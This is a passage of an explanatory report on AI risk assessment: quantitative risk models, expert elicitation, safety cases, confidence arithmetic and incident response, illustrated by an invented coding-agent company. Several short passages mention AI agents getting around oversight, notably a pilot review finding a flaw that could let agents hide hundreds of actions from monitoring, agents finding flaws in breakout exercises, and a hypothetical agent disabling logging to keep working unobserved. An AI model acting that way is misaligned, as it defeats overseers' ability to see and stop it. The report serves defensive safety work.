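Most of this comes from the rare case. At 0.5 successes a year, the rare case happens once in 200 years, so the company's own records are unlikely to contain one. An expert who thinks of a typical incident will estimate $20,000, which is too low by a factor of six. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method. They ask experts for a range around the average damage, which probably underestimates the total when a few extreme events cause much of it. They recommend modelling such events separately.

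Simulation can also produce too narrow a range if the computer draws each input separately, because high values for some inputs tend to cancel low values for others. But an expert who underestimates AI at one step of an attack may well underestimate it at the next. SaferAI's modellers therefore take all the inputs in a given draw from the same expert, which preserves such patterns.

### Likelihood and severity bands

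Where there is little or no history, Wisakanto and colleagues think that precise probabilities are the wrong thing to ask for. Their assessors choose a band instead, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", and the bands span orders of magnitude. Severity bands run from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and a matrix with ten risk levels combines the two judgements. To help with the likelihood, they suggest a short chain:

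P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability) × P(harm | misuse)

Bands suit the coding company's attempt rate, since the company couldn't justify choosing 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 12,000. They are also quick to apply to a long list of hazards. But they hide smaller changes. If the company improved the log check to miss 6 percent of attempts instead of 10, the estimated number of successes would fall by 40 percent but might well stay in the same band. A result near the edge of a band can also move into the next one after a trivial change.

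### Structured expert elicitation

Whether the analyst uses bands or ranges, many of the inputs have to come from experts. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a structured way to ask them. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The group then compares answers and discusses the reasons for them, and each expert gives a second, private answer. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically, so the group does not have to agree.

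For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Experts choose their own range and then say how confident they are in it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence.

The discussion often matters because people have understood the question differently. At the coding company, one engineer might put the attempt rate at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, then discover that the first was counting every probe of an outside server and the second only completed logins. Averaging their first answers would not have given a valid estimate of either rate.

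The protocol takes a lot of skilled labour. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single risk model of ransomware attacks on small companies.

The answers also showed that expert judgement can be uneven. Experts whose best guesses are far from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, since they have more reason to doubt themselves. Among the nine, the correlation between distance from the average and width of range was as high as 0.8 for some experts but only 0.08 for others. One expert, asked how much AI would help attackers, gave a value one third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer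 at every level of AI ability.

As a check on its reviewers, SaferAI sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their explanations. The expert objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer, and spotting an implausible number is easier than producing a correct one.

### From benchmark scores to attacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to connect AI test results to a single step of an attack in an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, criminals have already tricked their way into a large company's systems and need to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent.

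The researchers chose five of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each challenge, the experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI could reliably solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that AI's help.

They put it at 30 to 35 percent with the AI models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with an AI that could solve the hardest exercises. If nothing else in the attack changed, the second range would mean 1.6 to 2.6 times as many successful attacks as without AI.

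The evidence behind those percentages is thin. Only seven experts answered every question, and they had 15 minutes for each exercise, including the discussion. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question, and the remaining experts still disagreed widely.

A clear advantage of this design is that the experts did not have to predict how fast AI would improve. They estimated what would follow from a given level of ability, and anyone can look up the estimate for a newer model once its test results are available. Scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench exercises in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20 percent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than half by that autumn. A panel asked to forecast those scores could easily have guessed too low. However, the mapping stops at the hardest exercise, so it gives no estimate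 for an AI whose abilities exceed what the benchmark can measure.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The larger SaferAI study covered nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. In seven of them, the estimated yearly damage was higher when attackers had the AI available in October 2025 than when they had no useful AI. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimate was lower.

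Murray and colleagues attribute the two decreases partly to how they obtained the numbers. The nine human experts had provided estimates only for the ransomware model for small companies. For the other eight models, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. These simulated experts gave a substantive reason for the decreases, which was that current AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. As in the coding company's simulation, cutting off the high end of a range lowers the average, so some of the apparent fall in risk came from the change in the ranges' shape.

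Human and simulated experts both estimated one of the models, so their answers could be compared. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6 percent on average. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, the simulated experts' answers were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts'. Because the model multiplies these quantities, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times larger.

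The models also mix optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their methods in response, both of which raise the estimate. They also omit entirely new kinds of attack and rare, extreme losses, which lowers it. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so it would be a mistake to read the results as a neutral best estimate. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think comparisons between attacks, and between steps within an attack, can help defenders set priorities.

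### The 2026 biology trial

Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 were also given access to leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 served as the comparison group.

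The main outcome was the number of people who completed the three core tasks, which was four in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

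Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggest some benefit. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. But the AI models often recommended wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

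Anyone who puts this result into a risk model has to allow for everything from a quarter less success to more than two and a half times as much, and this is for one input from an unusually large and careful study. Mishandling the interval makes it wider still. An analyst who applied the single-task figure to three tasks in a row would get

1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9

with a range from about 0.4 to 18 if all three tasks were at the same end of the interval. Hong and colleagues' own estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Their model took account of differences between people and between tasks, which the simple multiplication ignores.

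The estimate also depends on the choice of test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, an odds ratio of 4.16 with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A risk model that applied this figure to laboratory bench work would probably have overstated how much AI helped in 2025.

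The laboratory trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and used AI models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants could not ask anyone for help and had only eight weeks, which made it harder. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so its upper limit of 2.62 may not hold for models released since.

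### The dispute over false precision

One objection to numbers like "0.5 successes a year" is that they make guesses look like measurements. A manager who reads the figure in a summary may never see the range from 0.05 to 25. A developer that wants to release a product can choose favourable, individually defensible inputs until the result falls below the limit.

SaferAI's methodology paper anticipates claims such as 90 percent confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion, but the companion paper, which applies the method, warns readers not to rely on the exact figures it reports.

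Supporters of numerical estimates reply that a pass or fail verdict depends on the same kinds of judgement and makes them harder to see. When the coding company tested itself against its ten-minute limit, it assumed that one safeguard would fail and the others would work. In effect, it treated a joint failure as too unlikely to analyse, although nobody had written down its probability. The risk model requires an estimate of that probability, and anyone who disagrees with it can propose a different one.

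Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses don't change, somebody has to review the model, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase risk is consistent with almost any outcome. Regulators can also compare a number with a limit. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

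The argument that numerical estimates can be proved wrong holds in principle but is weaker in practice. Many victims of cyberattacks never report them, and AI models and attackers' habits change at the same time, so it is hard to tell why losses rise or fall. Murray and colleagues hope to test their method by publishing predictions before experiments like the biology trial. Until this has been done several times, the estimates rest mostly on agreement between experts, who could all be wrong.

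Whether the precision is false depends largely on how the reader uses the number. If the coding company had set a limit of one success a year, some of its estimates would be above the limit and others below, and it would be misleading to choose the estimate of 0.5 to claim that the limit was met. The comparison between the last two columns of the table is much more reliable, because removing the weakness that the two safeguards share cuts the number of successes by a factor of five at every attempt rate.

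The table also suggests measuring the attempt rate first, because it changes the answer a hundredfold and the company can learn about it from its own gateway. If the gateway stops 95 percent of attempts, a month's records should contain about 80 blocked attempts at the highest rate, 8 at the middle rate, and one or none at the lowest. Those records would narrow the range considerably within weeks. They would not show how often both safeguards fail together, because an attempt that gets past both leaves no alert.

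## Deciding what a safety case should rest on

The coding company now has two results for the same failure. Its response to an unauthorised login passed the pessimistic test in 7 minutes, and its risk model estimates 0.5 to 2.5 successful attempts a year. (All figures for the company are invented.) Whoever writes the safety case has to decide what each result can support.

### Four questions

| Question | Answer that favours a bounded, pessimistic test | Answer that favours an estimate |
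|---|---|---|
| Is there a validated model of the system? | No | Yes |
| Is any occurrence tolerable? | No | Yes, up to a limit |
| What is the decision? | Whether to release | Where to spend effort |
| Who will check the work? | Outsiders with little time or access | Specialists who can see the data |

The answers can differ between parts of one system. Nobody has a validated model of what the coding agent will attempt, so the company is safer assuming that the agent attempts the login. But the company has timed its automatic cut-off in 59 drills, so it can realistically estimate how long the cut-off takes.

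People who say that a failure must never happen often don't mean it, since the company could avoid the risk entirely by not building the system. Theft of the model's weights may be a failure that the company cannot tolerate even once, because it can never get the copy back. An estimate of one theft in 50 years would not show that the risk is tolerable, so the company should look for a fixed barrier and test it under bad conditions. A yearly frequency is more useful for faulty changes that engineers can reverse in an hour, because banning changes would do more harm than the faults do.

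For a release decision, a limit set in advance is harder to bend than an estimate. Spending decisions are different. The weakness that the gateway and the log check share adds about two successful attempts a year, at an average cost of $119,800 each:

2 × $119,800 = $239,600

A detection method that removed the weakness for $50,000 a year would probably be worth buying, but the 7-minute pass gives no reason to do so.

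An outside reviewer with a week can repeat a drill and time it. To check the risk model, the reviewer would have to judge the attempt rate, the range of possible damage and every assumption of independence.

Reviewers may also have to check whether anybody at the company understands the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Developers now work under time pressure and can have an AI write a coherent document that nobody has thought through. The paper proposes that decision-makers state what they understand and what they don't, and back this up with tests of whether they can explain, predict and challenge the argument. The researchers devised such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants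 to use a coding agent, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### The argument for a bounded set

1. A safety case is worth little unless someone other than its author can check it.
2. A reviewer can check whether a system stays within fixed limits in a short list of failures.
3. No reviewer can check a forecast of everything an AI system might do.
4. Every safety case should therefore contain at least a bounded set of tested failures.

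Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw up an adequate list of failure scenarios for advanced AI. General-purpose models can do so many things, and developers understand these capabilities so poorly, that the list would not be complete or stable. Models can also find ways around a rule, so a boundary that looks well defined may not hold. And nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as humans losing control of AI.

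OpenAI had a milder version of this problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and then restored limited access.

Defenders of the bounded set can accept all of this, because they claim only that the set is a minimum. A system that fails a listed test has a known problem, even if the list is incomplete. This seems right, but failing a test gives a developer much stronger grounds to hold a system back than passing every test gives to release it.

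### The argument for estimates

1. No useful system is free of risk, so the decision is whether the risk is tolerable.
2. A tolerable risk is an amount of harm with a probability attached, such as a one in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people.
3. A pass on a list of scenarios has no probability attached.
4. Only an estimate can therefore show that the risk is tolerable.

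One reply is that regulators can set limits that already reflect how much risk they will tolerate. A nuclear operator can show that its cladding stays below 2,200°F without calculating how many deaths a year this prevents, because the regulator has already decided what the limit is for. Few limits for AI have been thought through as carefully, so the reply is weaker there.

The more practical difficulty is that the estimates are imprecise. The coding company's ran from 0.05 to 25 successful attempts a year. The company can't tell from that range whether it meets a limit of one a year, but it can tell that it fails a limit of one in 1,000 years, because even the lowest estimate is 50 times too high. Tolerable frequencies for severe harm are very low, so rough estimates will more often justify rejecting a system than approving it.

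Developers could also choose the threshold after seeing the estimate. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement that would prevent this, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with thresholds they have already set.

### SaferAI's argument for both

Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI argue that AI needs fixed guarantees as well as estimates:

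1. All five industries in their survey combine deterministic and probabilistic methods.
2. Some AI harms would be so severe that their probability must be zero.
3. Only a deterministic proof could provide that assurance.
4. Proofs cannot cover everything else that might go wrong, so developers also need estimates.

The survey gives good support for the claim that industries combine the methods:

| Industry | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
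|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant withstands its design basis accidents | Frequencies for thousands of accident sequences |
| Civil aviation | The aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | A matrix of likelihood and severity for hazards |
| Banking | The bank withstands a prescribed recession or market fall | Value-at-risk and similar measures of loss |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known weaknesses, largely ignoring likelihood | Simulated losses in money |
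| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selected new hazards, such as lithium-ion battery fires |

Aircraft manufacturers have to show that a plane can climb after an engine failure, however rarely engines fail. This requirement resembles the nuclear single failure criterion. Aviation relied mainly on such rules until the late 1990s, when it began to add systematic risk management. Regulators had recognised that complying with design rules did not prevent accidents that arose from combinations of people, procedures and equipment.

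Banks, by contrast, start with a statistical estimate of their losses. If a bank's one-day, 95 percent value-at-risk is $1 million, it has a 95 percent chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day. It will lose more on about one trading day a month, and the figure doesn't show how much more. Banks can calculate the average loss on those bad days, but that also depends on a statistical model. Regulators therefore also prescribe a severe recession and ask whether the bank would survive it, however unlikely the recession is.

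The Navy's SUBSAFE programme hardly mixes the methods when it certifies a submarine. It accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or testing. Nobody can verify a probabilistic risk assessment this way, so the Navy does not certify on one. SUBSAFE also separates responsibility for design, for materials, and for construction and testing, so that each can be checked independently. Engineers use probabilities mainly where a technology is too new for objective quality evidence to exist. An AI developer that used probabilities in the same way would need estimates for the large part of its system that is new.

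The survey does not support the premise about zero probability. The industries it covers require a system to survive a named event under stated assumptions, which is a much weaker guarantee. A reactor that withstands every design basis accident can still melt in a worse one, and an aircraft that climbs after one engine failure may crash after two. The survey also cannot show that combining methods made these industries safe, since it includes no comparable industry that used only one.

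SaferAI's own criticism of fixed accident lists raises another problem, because developers who cannot list the accidents or prove how a model will behave cannot yet supply the deterministic half. Touzet and colleagues accept this and call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, developers can still set fixed requirements for things around the model, such as its network connections, passwords and shutdown mechanism. That is a good reason to use both methods now, but these requirements fall well short of proving that the worst harms cannot happen.

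### Confirmation bias and "paper safety"

People who write safety cases usually work for a company that wants approval. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases therefore invite confirmation bias, because people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to read ambiguous results favourably. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. At the coding company, an engineer who wants the log check to pass may test it with obvious logins rather than the slow, quiet ones that an engineer trying to make it fail would start with.

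Supporters of safety cases reply that a good case includes a search for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving that job to people outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case showed that this can work, though outside review helps less if the company decides what the reviewers may see. Estimates are open to the same bias as safety cases.

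Specialists from older industries have a different complaint. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In their field, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written about deciding whether to deploy a trained model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aerospace, where an engine's safety comes from decisions engineers make throughout its development, and testing is only one step.

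They also find gaps in the arguments. For example, in the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to confirm a decision somebody has already made.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases altogether, arguing that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues agree that developers should collect evidence about risk, but answer that doing so throughout development is the purpose of a proper safety case.

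Late tests will always matter more for AI than for engines, because an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training, whereas an engine designer can often predict from the design how a part will behave. This partly justifies AI researchers' reliance on testing, but a safety case should still cover earlier decisions, such as which dangerous material to remove from the training data.

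### Confidence in a whole case

A safety case can contain two kinds of probability, the chance of harm stated in a claim and the confidence that the claim deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is wrong one time in 20. The forecast is "sunny", and it deserves 95 percent confidence. Likewise, a developer could claim that a model poses no cyber risk, but have low confidence in so strong a claim. It could have more confidence in the claim that harm above a certain size has at most a 1 percent chance.

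The researchers tried to calculate confidence for a small part of the cyber template, using a method called Assurance 2.0. The assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then searches for defeaters, and finally judges the doubts that remain. The part they chose had seven components, all of which had to be true. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each, and the doubts are independent, the overall confidence is

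0.95^7 ≈ 0.70

A more cautious method adds up the 5 percent doubt in each of the seven components, which leaves an overall confidence of 1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65. Under either method, the assessor needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each component to reach 95 percent overall. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be very hard for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

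Multiplying can mislead, however, because the doubts are seldom independent. If all seven components depend on the same capability tests, they may well be true or false together, and the overall confidence could be as high as 95 percent. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the seven judgements are compatible with anything from 65 to 95 percent.

Dependence has the opposite effect when two arguments support the same claim. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. If half of each argument's doubt comes from tests they share, the chance is about 5 percent.

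Multiplying confidence levels also favors vague arguments, because doubts lower the score only if someone has written them down. When an author splits a broad claim into ten precise ones, each with a confidence below 100 percent, the score falls even though the argument has become easier to check.

Limited confidence also restricts how small a risk a safety case can credibly support. Suppose that an analysis puts a harm at once in 1,000 years, that the reader is 95 percent confident in it, and that if the analysis is wrong the harm happens once every two years. The expected frequency is

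0.95 × 1/1,000 + 0.05 × 1/2 ≈ 0.026

That is about once in 38 years. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so refining the 1,000-year figure would barely change the total.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that numerical confidence is difficult to justify but that trying to calculate it can improve a safety case. A developer can use even rough numbers to decide which defeaters to investigate first, based on how likely each one is to be correct, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

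### How each result enters the argument

Suppose the coding company's main claim is that running the agents internally poses no unacceptable risk to other organisations. The company's results support different parts of the argument for that claim.

| Result | Claim that it supports | What the company must also show |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic test: 7 minutes | If the log check detects a login, the agent's access ends within 10 minutes, even if the fast alarm fails | The test covers the credible logins, and no other single failure is worse |
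| 59 drills: slowest 8 minutes | With 95 percent confidence, at least 95 percent of such logins end within 8 minutes | The drills resemble real logins, and the system has not changed |
| Risk model: 0.5 to 2.5 a year | Successful attempts are rare enough to tolerate | The attempt rate is realistic, and the limit was set in advance |

Somebody summarising the case for a board could easily drop the "if" from the first claim and shorten it to "Unauthorised access ends within 10 minutes", which the test does not support.

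If the company wants to argue for a particular frequency, it should state that frequency in the claim, so that the argument has to justify it. The company can also use an estimate to support another part of the argument. For example, a low frequency could help explain why a scenario is not on the list.

### Current practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

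The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the proposed measures. Developers would track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity, and run a live alarm that alerts a person on call and pauses the training run. A reviewer could inspect most of these controls, so they are closer to a bounded test than to an estimate of harm. They also partly address the York group's complaint because they apply during training, though they do not cover deployment.

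OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader process, in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release to customers. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

A safety case needs evidence even for a barrier that seems too fixed to need a probability, such as "no internet access". The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws during such exercises. OpenAI said it fixed them, and it resumed training on October 1. The article also says that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI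 told the reviewers it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

GovAI's analysts noted that Anthropic's Risk Reports also rely largely on self-reporting, so both companies face the question of who can check their evidence.

No regulator in these accounts does for AI what the NRC does for reactors. AISI, the British government's AI testing body, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help develop good practice and is not seeking to impose requirements. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. He thinks OpenAI's safety-case guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully implemented them, but is unsure they would be enough.

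In December 2026 the Greek news site InfoCom reported that OpenAI's leaders had also proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability limit. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI publishes, because those values come from its internal code.

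### The 7-minute pass and the 2.5 events a year

The coding company's two results look contradictory. If the system stops an unauthorised login within 7 minutes, a manager might ask, how can up to 2.5 attempts a year succeed? The answer is that the two analyses cover different attempts. At the middle attempt rate, a year looks like this:

| What happens | Safeguards independent | Log check misses half of what the gateway misses |
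|---|---|---|
| The agents attempt an unauthorised action | 100 | 100 |
| The gateway stops it | 95 | 95 |
| The log check detects it and triggers the cut-off | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Neither safeguard detects it | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The pessimistic test applies to the third row, because the company assumed that the log check worked. The risk model counts the attempts in the last row, where both safeguards fail and nothing triggers the cut-off. The single failure criterion did not require the company to analyse that combination.

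Even the attempts in the third row can do harm. An agent may change a supplier's records for 7 minutes, and the company counts this as a pass only because its engineers think the supplier could still restore the records. A supplier that tolerates no unauthorised access would count the events in both rows, which total five a year in either column.

If the company's limit is one undetected success a year, it meets the limit only if the safeguards are independent, which it has good reason to doubt. The company could not honestly cite the 7-minute result in the safety case as an answer to that problem. A cut-off that worked in 3 minutes would reduce the damage in the third row but would not change the last row. Deleting the old passwords would reduce the number of attempts that can succeed in both rows.

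## Writing an incident response plan from the scenarios

Based on the risk model, the coding company can expect its agents to break into outside systems about five times a year and its staff to miss some of the break-ins. (All the company's figures are still invented.) The safety case may include an argument that this is tolerable, but the engineer on call needs an incident response plan for when an alarm sounds and nobody knows why. The plan has to specify what signal starts it, who may act, what they do first, whom they inform and when, and how service resumes.

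### From scenario to plan

The signal must be something people or equipment can observe. "An agent logs in to a supplier's system without authorisation" describes the scenario, but staff will see only an alert from the log check, a gap in the logs or a burst of traffic. If both safeguards miss the login, the first signal may be a phone call from the supplier, so the company should give its suppliers a number that somebody answers at night.

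The plan should establish in advance who has the authority to act. In Mylius's scenario of a late shutdown, the security staff could not overrule the research leadership. The coding company can avoid this by letting the engineer on call stop every agent without asking anyone. Restarting them should require two people, because the pressure to restart grows while 1,000 agents are idle.

The first actions must be simple enough for somebody who has just woken up. The IAEA lets analysts assume that plant staff will act correctly only if the circumstances allow it. Analysts must consider the working environment, the written procedures, and the staff's training and access to information. The engineer on call therefore needs a copy of the plan that opens without the company network, and a login that still works if the incident has disabled the usual login service.

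The plan also needs a deadline for informing each person who needs to know, and a message that makes sense before anyone knows the cause. It should state the conditions for resuming service too, because a company that waits until the incident to choose them will be choosing when it most wants the agents back.

### Realistic timing

When analysts test a reactor design conservatively, they assume that operators take perhaps 30 minutes to act. This is sensible for a test because it leads the designer to add automatic protection. But people use an incident response plan to learn what they are likely to see and what to do next, so its timeline has to be realistic.

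This is why the IAEA allows the fully realistic option for justifying the operator actions that procedures prescribe. It warns that some conservative assumptions give misleading sequences of events and timescales. Analysts who prepare emergency procedures typically simulate the accident realistically and vary the timing of each action to find how long operators have to act. They then check the finished procedure against the simulation. Trained operators usually also try it on a plant simulator to confirm that they can finish in time and that the plant ends in a safe state.

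A pessimistic timeline could lead the coding company to the wrong action. Its conservative test assumed that the stolen password allowed changes to every record. A planner who expected this to happen might tell staff to wipe the agents' machines and ask the supplier to restore everything from a backup. If one agent had changed only a dozen records, restoring the backup would erase the supplier's genuine work since it was made, and wiping the machines would destroy the evidence of which records to correct.

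Pessimism can also make a useful action look pointless. The company's engineers expect lasting damage after about 20 minutes. If the engineer on call takes 30 minutes to decide, a manual stop button comes too late. But suppose that in practice calls the engineers took between 5 and 18 minutes to decide, and typically 9. If both automatic cut-offs failed, the usual sequence would be

4 minutes to detect + 9 to decide + 2 to withdraw access = 15 minutes

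The button would miss the company's ten-minute limit, so the safety case can't rely on it. It would still usually prevent lasting damage, which is a good reason to include it in the plan.

Realistic times can mislead too, because about half of responses take longer than the typical one. If the decision takes 18 minutes, the total is 24 minutes. The company can use typical times to put the steps in order and slow times to decide when somebody else should take over. It should also practise for mistakes. The IAEA notes that some countries let analysts treat an operator's error during recovery as the single failure. At the coding company, the equivalent might be an engineer stopping the wrong group of agents.

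### Event-based and symptom-based procedures

In an event-based procedure, the operator first diagnoses which accident has happened, then follows the instructions for it. The instructions can be precise because their writers knew what had broken, but an operator who gets the diagnosis wrong will follow the wrong ones.

On March 28, 1979, the operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, misread an accident. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should soon have closed again, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close.

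The falling pressure pointed to a leak. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and no instrument showed the level in the core. The operators concluded that the system had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. No one shut off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

After the accident, the NRC required plant owners to reanalyse accidents and rewrite their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms before they had identified the cause. With symptom-based procedures, operators check whether the plant is still doing the few things that keep it safe. The IAEA lists three fundamental safety functions: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the fuel, and confining radioactive material. If the core is losing its cooling, the operator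 restores the flow of water, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or a failed pump.

Reactor operators still diagnose accidents. Under the guidelines for Westinghouse plants, for example, a crew that has identified the accident follows the instructions for it. Meanwhile, someone keeps checking the safety functions, and the crew switches to other instructions if any of those functions is threatened.

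The coding company could choose its own safety functions: the agents stay out of systems they have no permission to use, staff can see what the agents are doing, and staff can stop them. Unexpected outbound traffic threatens the first function, and a loss of logs threatens the second. Under a symptom-based plan, either symptom is enough reason to close the agents' outside connections before anyone knows the cause.

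This matters most when logs stop arriving. The usual cause is a fault in the logging software, so an engineer with an event-based plan would sensibly look there first. But if an agent has disabled the logging, it can keep working unobserved while the engineer investigates.

Like the misleading light, a dashboard might show "access withdrawn" as soon as the cut-off sends its command, even though the connection to the supplier is still open. The engineer should check the traffic through the gateway instead.

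A response based on symptoms is cruder than one based on a correct diagnosis, and it will often turn out to have been unnecessary. An attacker who learns that a gap in the logs stops 1,000 agents could also cause gaps on purpose. The first action therefore has to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, or engineers will start to delay it.

### What AI developers have published

Anthropic said in its 2025 policy that it would develop internal procedures for three kinds of incident: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and severe jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or vulnerabilities in a released model. The company also promised exercises to test its readiness.

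The policy did not include the procedures, but it described some planned responses elsewhere. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide at once, the company might block certain responses or switch customers to a less capable model in a particular field. If these measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model, and could release it again once the safeguards met the required standard. This plan has a trigger, an action and a condition for resuming service. However, the trigger is a finding about what the model can do, and an incident may begin without such a finding.

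For jailbreaks, Anthropic had described its intentions in more detail in October 2024. Monitoring software or outside researchers would find the jailbreak, and the company would start on a patch. If the patch was not ready immediately, staff would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime, and human reviewers would handle unclear cases. The description was non-binding and contained no deadlines.

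In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Neither serves the purpose of the three scenarios. The roadmap lists goals that, as GovAI notes, Anthropic calls "no hard commitments", and the reports appear every three to six months. Anthropic's summary of its changes up to May 2026 does not mention the scenarios or the exercises, although it may well have kept both internally. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not give its staff criteria for what would trigger a pause.

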